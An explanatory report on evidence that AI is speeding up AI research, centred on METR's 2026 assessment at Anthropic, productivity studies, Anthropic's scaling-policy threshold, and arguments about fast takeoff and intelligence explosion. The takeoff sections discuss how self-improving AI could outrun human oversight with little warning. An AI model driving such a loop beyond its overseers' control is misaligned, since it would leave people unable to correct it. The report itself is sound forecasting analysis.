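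In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce each of ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models while largely preserving the models' other abilities. Anthropic reports that, for deception in a small model, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers under the same rules. In one run, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts. Trying so many methods is an advantage when public tests can score each one, but it is of little use when nobody knows how to score the results.

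Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, then asked models what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

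The weight these tests deserve depends on what AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from researchers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that excel at scored tasks could speed up much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI development depends on open-ended questions like theirs.

### From productivity to the pace of AI progress

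None of these studies directly measures the pace of AI progress. The table shows whether each would likely give too high or too low an estimate of how much AI currently raises AI researchers' productivity.

| Evidence | What it measures | Likely error | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Task speed-up | Too low | The tools date from early 2025 |
| METR's second trial | Task speed-up | Too low | Keen users and suitable tasks are missing |
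| METR's survey | Felt productivity | Too high | People overestimate their gains |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests | Probably too high | The company was unusually favourable to AI |
| Demirer and colleagues, commits | Coding activity | Too high | Later stages hold back the gains |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | Finished software | Unclear | Adopters chose their moment, but releases lag behind code |
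| Kirgis and colleagues | Research without human direction | Too low | Researchers normally direct and correct AI |
| Anthropic's scored tasks | Performance on chosen problems | Too high | Much research has no automatic score |

Even an accurate productivity figure would have to be converted into a speedup in algorithmic progress. With λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, at 0.6 as before, multiplying productivity by 1.3, 1.46 or 2 would at first make algorithms improve 1.17, 1.25 or 1.5 times as fast, respectively. A shortage of chips for experiments would lower all three speedups.

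Gains of this size would be hard to see in public data. Better algorithms account for a little under half of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, so if they improved 1.25 times as fast, effective compute would grow about 12% faster. If capability scores sped up by the same proportion, the ECI would rise by about 15.6 points a year instead of 14. AI could therefore already be helping researchers substantially without causing an acceleration detectable in the scores of a few new models.

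## Evidence from inside AI companies

Employees of an AI company can see how fast its models are improving before outsiders can, because they use unreleased models. They also know how much computing power and staff time went into each model, which helps them tell whether faster progress comes from a feedback loop or a bigger budget. Until late 2026, most of what the public knew about this came from the companies. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

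### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, according to thezvi. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

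METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

The assessment's main weakness is that outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),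 he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Readers can examine METR's chart of test scores, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

### A doubled rate of progress

The chart uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. thezvi quotes METR's main result that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the new rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

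METR's overall conclusion, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is less precise. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for reasons to find one.

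The confidence interval for the test scores is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Such assumptions can stretch or compress the upper end of the scale. Suppose an index rises by 15 points in one year and 28 in the next. If the true gaps in difficulty between the hardest tasks are half those on the index, the second rise should be 14 points, and there was no acceleration. However, the lowest estimates seem to be unusual. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version of METR's analysis still gave a figure of around two.

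When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise was only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, and the comparison would then understate its progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but, according to Rodriguez, came away convinced.

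The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 20 points a year and it slowed to 15 during that period, then 29 points a year is only 1.45 times the normal pace.

The index also mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. It can miss real gains as well. According to Rodriguez, METR points out that AI's mathematics scores have not been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

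### One jump or a steeper line

Judging by Anthropic's public models alone, the faster rise could be due to one large training run, with no change in the underlying pace. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time gain. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large run adds another 10. The index rises by 25 points that year, which looks like a 1.67-fold acceleration, then by 15 again the next year. Distinguishing such a jump from a lasting change requires several models from after the jump, and the public had seen few.

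METR had data on three more models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most of Anthropic's employees got access. The new models continued the steep line, which would not have happened if the earlier rise had been a single jump. According to thezvi, they also raised the estimate to METR's 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

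The extra models are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated models would be. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and suspects they are versions of the same underlying models. Their scores differ from the public ones by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if the slope then rises to 1.63 times its earlier value.

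The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar objection. Rodriguez reports his view that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for the jump at Mythos. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That evidence may give METR good reason to believe in a doubling, but outsiders can't use it to settle the disagreement. Based on the public chart alone, a jump plus an acceleration of 1.4 to 1.6 times is about as defensible as a doubling without a jump.

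nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, responded to METR's report with an explanation that needs no feedback loop at all. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but they did so by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from AI agents, which were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving a year later.

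METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which counts against the idea that Anthropic simply began to use more compute for reinforcement learning. But a company can move compute between training stages, or use it better, without increasing the total any faster. To test nostalgebraist's explanation, outsiders would need Anthropic's compute figures for the separate stages, which METR saw.

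### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The estimate is subjective and very uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

It is also easy to misread. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, progress would still be 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9/1.18). The table applies the same calculation to other figures in dispute.

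| Pace compared with the earlier rate | AI's effect if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's effect if it caused 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 times | 1.13 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.30 times | 1.17 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.61 times | 1.31 times |
| 3 times | 2.14 times | 1.50 times |

AI speeds up progress in every case, but by anything from 13% to more than twofold.

Timing is part of the public evidence for AI's role, since the steeper line begins around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. The interviews were more mixed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

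Anthropic's staff also estimated their own productivity in informal emoji polls on Slack. In October, they said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up, although it had slowed them down.

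Still, doubling overall progress would require a very large gain in researchers' productivity, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps.

Training compute and better algorithms both raise capability. If each contributed half of past growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall growth rate, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for other splits between compute and algorithms and for causes besides AI.

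Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to improve algorithms two to three times as fast.

Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the necessary gain grows for as long as the faster pace continues. Cotra thinks it might be around tenfold after several months.

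Tenfold is close to the 12-fold average in the polls, but both numbers are very rough, so the match is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's result also depends heavily on her starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in Ord's reading, algorithms have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and the same method gives a labour gain of about 3.2-fold before the last step. That is much closer to what earlier surveys found.

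Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code the company's staff write, and the discussion of his post shows why this is difficult. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of both. If writing code took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as much research, which would need twice as much code. If code output rose well beyond twofold, then either people were writing code they didn't need, or code could replace some of the thinking. These explanations have opposite implications for the pace of research.

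So far, AI contributes mainly by helping people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress over the next 12 months, including shortages of data, ideas or compute for experiments. It found no clear evidence of any, and it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it is not confident in the result. A lack of bottlenecks also would not show that the loop has passed the threshold at which it sustains itself, because growing budgets for chips could keep progress going even with a weaker loop.

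### Anthropic's statements during 2026

Well before METR's visit, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

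A later version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, included a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to more compute or other inputs.

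In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

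The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The comparison period matters more, because METR's doubling is relative to the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold is relative to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had previously sustained a pace faster than METR's average, a doubling by METR's measure would fall short of the threshold.

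In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

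The index cannot be converted directly into a pace of progress. Even if the work that Claude leads took people no time, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35. Most of any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74%, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

Anthropic's published estimates of the acceleration rose during the autumn. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put it at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that a later filing says Anthropic has now met it, based on the current pace and what the company expects from its next models. Expected progress counts under the policy, so this is partly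 a forecast and not a new measurement. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a separate report with the company's own analysis.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and choose the priorities. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants an AI researcher by March 2028.

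Naam calculates that OpenAI's models have an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes on real tasks, which is much less impressive. From June to October, this horizon also grew far more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, would predict. If AI was speeding up OpenAI's research, the effect barely showed in this measure.

This is compatible with OpenAI's report that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Under METR's formula, October's success rates of 80% at 16 minutes and 46% at about 2.8 hours give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. If the 80% horizon had also been 16 minutes in March, the 50% horizon would have been only 57 minutes. The agents would then have become much better at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones. This is only an illustration, because Naam's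 adjustments may not apply to OpenAI's success rates.

The relevant horizon depends on how people use the agents. A researcher who can quickly spot failures benefits from an agent that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks. A feedback loop without people needs much greater reliability, because one mistake can ruin the steps that follow. The rise in the 50% horizon therefore fits OpenAI's claim to have a supervised intern, while the 80% horizon suggests that its agents are far from working alone.

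OpenAI also gives AI less credit for the recent acceleration in its pretraining than METR does for the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. However, METR's estimate covers Anthropic's acceleration as a whole, while OpenAI's account covers only pretraining, which is one stage of development.

Google has said less about the pace of its research. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports that AI generates half of Google's new code, but the studies of software developers show that little of such a gain may reach finished work. Naam calculates an even shorter time horizon for real tasks at Google than at OpenAI.

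Naam's data and METR's assessment can't be compared directly. METR found rapid progress on benchmarks at Anthropic, while Naam found slow progress on everyday work at OpenAI. Anthropic may be ahead of its rivals, which would explain the difference, or models at all of these companies may be improving faster on benchmarks than on everyday work. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's on how well its models do real tasks.

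## Whether a missing acceleration counts against fast takeoff

Before METR's report on Anthropic, public data showed little sign that AI was speeding up its own development, and sceptics took this as a reason to doubt a fast takeoff. The lack of acceleration is strong evidence against a fast takeoff if AI would have sped up research for years beforehand, but much weaker evidence if a takeoff would come with little warning.

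### Who expected early signs

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one, which will already speed up research and economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes more than 20 years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. During such a takeoff, AI could go from human-level to far superhuman within a few years, which would make it a fast takeoff by this report's definition, but one with plenty of warning.

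Yudkowsky expects less warning of a takeoff. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines how much an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. An AI just below the point where these gains become self-sustaining might have little effect on the world, so progress could look ordinary until shortly before the takeoff.

In an online chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected to the essay's claim that "slower takeoff means faster progress" as disingenuous (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). People who expect a slow takeoff may think AI will change the world well before superintelligence, but they usually also think this change is further away.

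His objection exposes a gap in the sceptical argument. Christiano's early signs should appear some time before superintelligence, whenever that arrives. If weaker AI speeds up research for the five years beforehand and superintelligence arrives in 2045, the acceleration would start in 2040. Its absence in 2025 is evidence that a takeoff isn't near, but only weak evidence about how fast a later one would be. It is more relevant to Yarrow's argument, which was about the next five years or so.

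Other writers doubt that an explosion will happen at all. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the question with Yudkowsky in 2008, expected most innovation to come in small steps from many teams, so that no single AI project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Steve Newman, in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, argues that a feedback loop can be real but too weak to sustain itself. In his example, a company spends $10 million a year on making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost and has nothing left over to pay for a bigger improvement.

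Newman expects AI research to get harder around human level, partly because a model can't learn to be much better than people from text that people wrote. He can imagine progress doubling for several years, or AI merely keeping progress going at its existing pace, as extreme ultraviolet lithography, an advanced way of printing chips, did for Moore's law. He does not think either would lead to an explosion. A sceptic like him can therefore accept a visible acceleration and still expect no explosion.

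Christiano now thinks the warning signs have arrived. In three lectures from November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says that recent events are roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. In an interview that month, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He also said that his most obvious forecasting mistake was expecting slower progress, according to thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

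He had changed his mind in the previous two months because of how well AI did on research tasks in computer science and mathematics, and because of data from Anthropic and METR. He considers the data consistent with a rough doubling of the pace over 6 to 12 months, and stresses that this doubling already includes the effects of diminishing returns and scarce computing power. That is a good answer to the view that these limits would have prevented any acceleration, but they could still become more severe.

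### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff before looking at the data, a the chance of seeing no acceleration if a fast takeoff is coming, and b the chance of seeing none if it isn't. After seeing no acceleration, the probability of a fast takeoff is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose p is 30% and b is 70%. I set b below 100% because new methods or bigger budgets could cause acceleration without a fast takeoff. Someone who believes in a threshold, like Yudkowsky, might set a at 60%, because a takeoff would probably give little warning. Someone who expects a gradual build-up, like Christiano, might set it at 30%. On the gradual view, seeing no acceleration lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to (0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 ×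 0.7), or about 16%.

| Probability of a fast takeoff | Threshold view | Gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 30% | 30% |
| After seeing no acceleration | 27% | 16% |
| After seeing acceleration | 36% | 50% |

Seeing no acceleration nearly halves the probability of fast takeoff on one view and barely changes it on the other. Anyone who lowers the probability after seeing no acceleration also has to raise it after seeing acceleration, since otherwise lowering it was not a response to evidence.

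Someone who finds the two views equally plausible would lower their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 22% after seeing no acceleration. Assuming a fast takeoff is coming, they should also raise their probability of the threshold view from one half to two thirds. A long period without acceleration thus makes a fast takeoff less likely, but makes it more likely that any fast takeoff would come as a surprise.

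Repeating the calculation for every year without acceleration would be a mistake, because the same cause can explain all of those years, so they aren't independent evidence. If they were, three of them would lower 30% to about 3% on the gradual view. Years in which AI was too weak to help researchers are almost no evidence, since everyone expected no acceleration then. When Yarrow wrote in April 2025, METR was still running the trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. Even people who were sure of a fast takeoff by 2030 might not have expected AI to be speeding up research by then.

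How much people should change their minds also depends on what they already expected. thezvi calls the assessment of Anthropic "the null METR report" because it confirmed what the company's staff had been saying. He changed his views only a little. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The report was much stronger evidence for anyone with expectations like Greenblatt's.

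The calculation assumes that any acceleration would be visible. Suppose that public data reveal a real acceleration only half the time and never give a false alarm. On the gradual view, the chance of seeing no acceleration then rises from 30% to 65% if a fast takeoff is coming, and from 70% to 85% if it isn't. Seeing none therefore lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 25%, rather than to 16%. Much of the sceptical argument's strength depends on how well outsiders can see what is happening.

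### How a feedback loop can go unseen

If new ideas get harder to find, that can cancel the effect of a feedback loop. Suppose the same yearly gain takes 40% more work each year, while a company's research staff grows by 20%. AI then has to make each researcher 17% more productive every year to keep progress steady. A chart of progress would show a straight line, even though progress would have slowed by 14% in the first year without AI's growing help. Newman suggests comparing improvements in AI with growth in research spending. He counts it against a takeoff if only exponentially growing budgets keep progress going, because budgets have to level off eventually. A more direct test would be to withhold AI from randomly chosen research projects and measure how much they slow down, though METR's second trial showed that people are reluctant to work without it. A loop that only offsets the growing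 difficulty of finding ideas would not cause a takeoff unless it became stronger.

The tasks AI can't do can also limit the gains from automating the rest. Newman estimates that automating half the tasks in AI research is roughly like doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many. Automating everything might be like having 100 times as many, limited by the supply of chips.

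Kwa (2026) gives an example of a large gain in one step of the research process. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, which he notes does not mean they did eight times as much research. If the code is as good and as concise as before, he calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but some of his colleagues at METR disagree. To detect such a feedback loop, outsiders would need to know which steps people still do and how fast those steps are being automated. Newman would watch for AI moving from routine code to designing training algorithms and new kinds of network. If that happened, a steady overall pace of progress would be little reassurance.

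The best models may also be unreleased. A constant delay between finishing a model and releasing it would shift the public trend line without changing its slope, but a growing delay can hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 30 points a year, twice the old pace of 15, while the delay grows from three months to nine over a year. During that year, the public sees only six months of internal progress, or 15 points, the same as the old pace.

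Company reports may not reveal such an acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders would see a hidden acceleration if companies regularly gave them internal test scores and the date on which each model became available to staff.

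Finally, the data may be too coarse to show a small acceleration. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year, a 20% faster pace adds only 3 points. Suppose a company releases six evenly spaced models in a year, and their scores typically miss the trend line by about 3 points. The 95% margin of error on the yearly pace is then about 7 points, too wide to distinguish 18 points a year from 15. After two years and 11 models, the margin falls to about 2.8 points, and the difference just becomes detectable. A doubled pace adds 15 points a year and would be visible within the first year. The absence of a visible change is therefore decent evidence against a recent doubling, but poor evidence against a feedback loop that speeds up progress by 20%.

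Real data can be even noisier. Lee points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anything from a slight fall to an 11-fold rise. People also judge slopes badly by eye. Todd says his logarithmic chart of AI companies' combined revenue looks "pretty linear", although its slope rose by almost 80% between 2024 and early 2026.

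More models, harder tests and data that do not depend on tests would all help with noise. In work for METR, for example, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked at public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

### From a doubled pace to a forecast

Inferring a fast takeoff from an observed acceleration needs the same care. Cotra writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR's 1.9-fold figure compares the average rates before and after October 2025, so it shows one change of slope and doesn't show that the slope will keep rising.

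The table gives the amount of progress in the following year under different assumptions, starting from a doubled pace.

| What happens to the doubled pace | Progress in the next year, in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It falls back to the old pace after six months | 1.5 |
| It stays the same | 2 |
| It doubles every 12 months | 2.9 |
| It doubles every 6 months | 4.3 |
| It doubles every 3 months | 10.8 |

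thezvi's summary of the interview with Christiano includes the possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year. From a doubled pace, this would require the pace to double again about every three months. Christiano thinks the doubling so far took 6 to 12 months, so ten years of progress in the next year would need acceleration much faster than any seen yet. A strong loop could produce this, because each round would take less time than the last, but the past doubling is not evidence that it will.

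Progress could speed up temporarily for several reasons. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. It still said the current rate suggested AGI within about three years, so a slowdown would not necessarily mean that AGI is far off.

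Newman makes a related point about S-curves, which start out exponential and later flatten. The first half looks just like exponential growth, so a steep rise doesn't reveal where the curve will flatten. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) argues that AI has grown so fast partly by drawing on resources that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and people had stored vast amounts of text digitally. According to the post, the world's supply of AI computing power has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or about fivefold a year. The post predicts that some of these advantages will run out. Drawing on existing resources explains a fast pace better than it explains the recent doubling at Anthropic, which METR is confident did not come from faster growth in training compute.

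Other evidence makes further acceleration more plausible. According to The Indian Express, METR believes that AI's contribution at Anthropic has been growing over time, as it would if the feedback loop were strengthening. METR also found no clear bottleneck for the coming year. But much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, and METR says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very uncertain about how to interpret it.

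Bayes' rule also limits how much a doubling should change a sceptic's mind. The illustration assumed a 30% chance of seeing an acceleration if there is no fast takeoff. Newman had already allowed for several years of doubled progress with no explosion, so a sceptic like him might put that chance at 50%. On the gradual view, seeing an acceleration would then raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 38%, rather than to the 50% in the illustration. Christiano's one-in-three estimate shouldn't raise it much further, because he based it partly on the same data.

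More scores from Anthropic could help distinguish a steady new pace from a rising one. At 29 points a year, its index would rise by about 7 points in three months and 15 in six. If the pace doubled every three months, the index would rise by about 10 points in three months and 31 in six. The difference would be too small to be sure of after three months but clear after six. By then, though, a pace that doubled every three months would be four times what it was at the start. Scores from unreleased models would therefore be much more useful than scores published months later.

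### Why Moore's law is a poor test for a feedback loop

AI progress can outpace Moore's law without a feedback loop. Training compute has outpaced it mainly because companies spent more money, which they could have done even if AI had never written any code.

A field can progress at exactly the pace of Moore's law with a feedback loop already at work, because Moore's law itself includes one. As Newman's examples show, engineers design chips with demanding software, and better chips run that software faster. This loop has existed for decades, but chips have not improved at an ever faster rate.

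Even an explosive feedback loop could start slowly. Suppose chip engineers were programs running on the chips they design, and each doubling of chip speed took them two years of their own working time. The first doubling would take two years. The engineers would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. If nothing else held them back, speed would become infinite after four years, but progress in the first two years would look no faster than Moore's law.

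If each doubling instead took twice as much of the engineers' working time as the last, every doubling would take two years. The first two years would be identical in both cases, so comparing the pace over that period with Moore's law could not distinguish the two.
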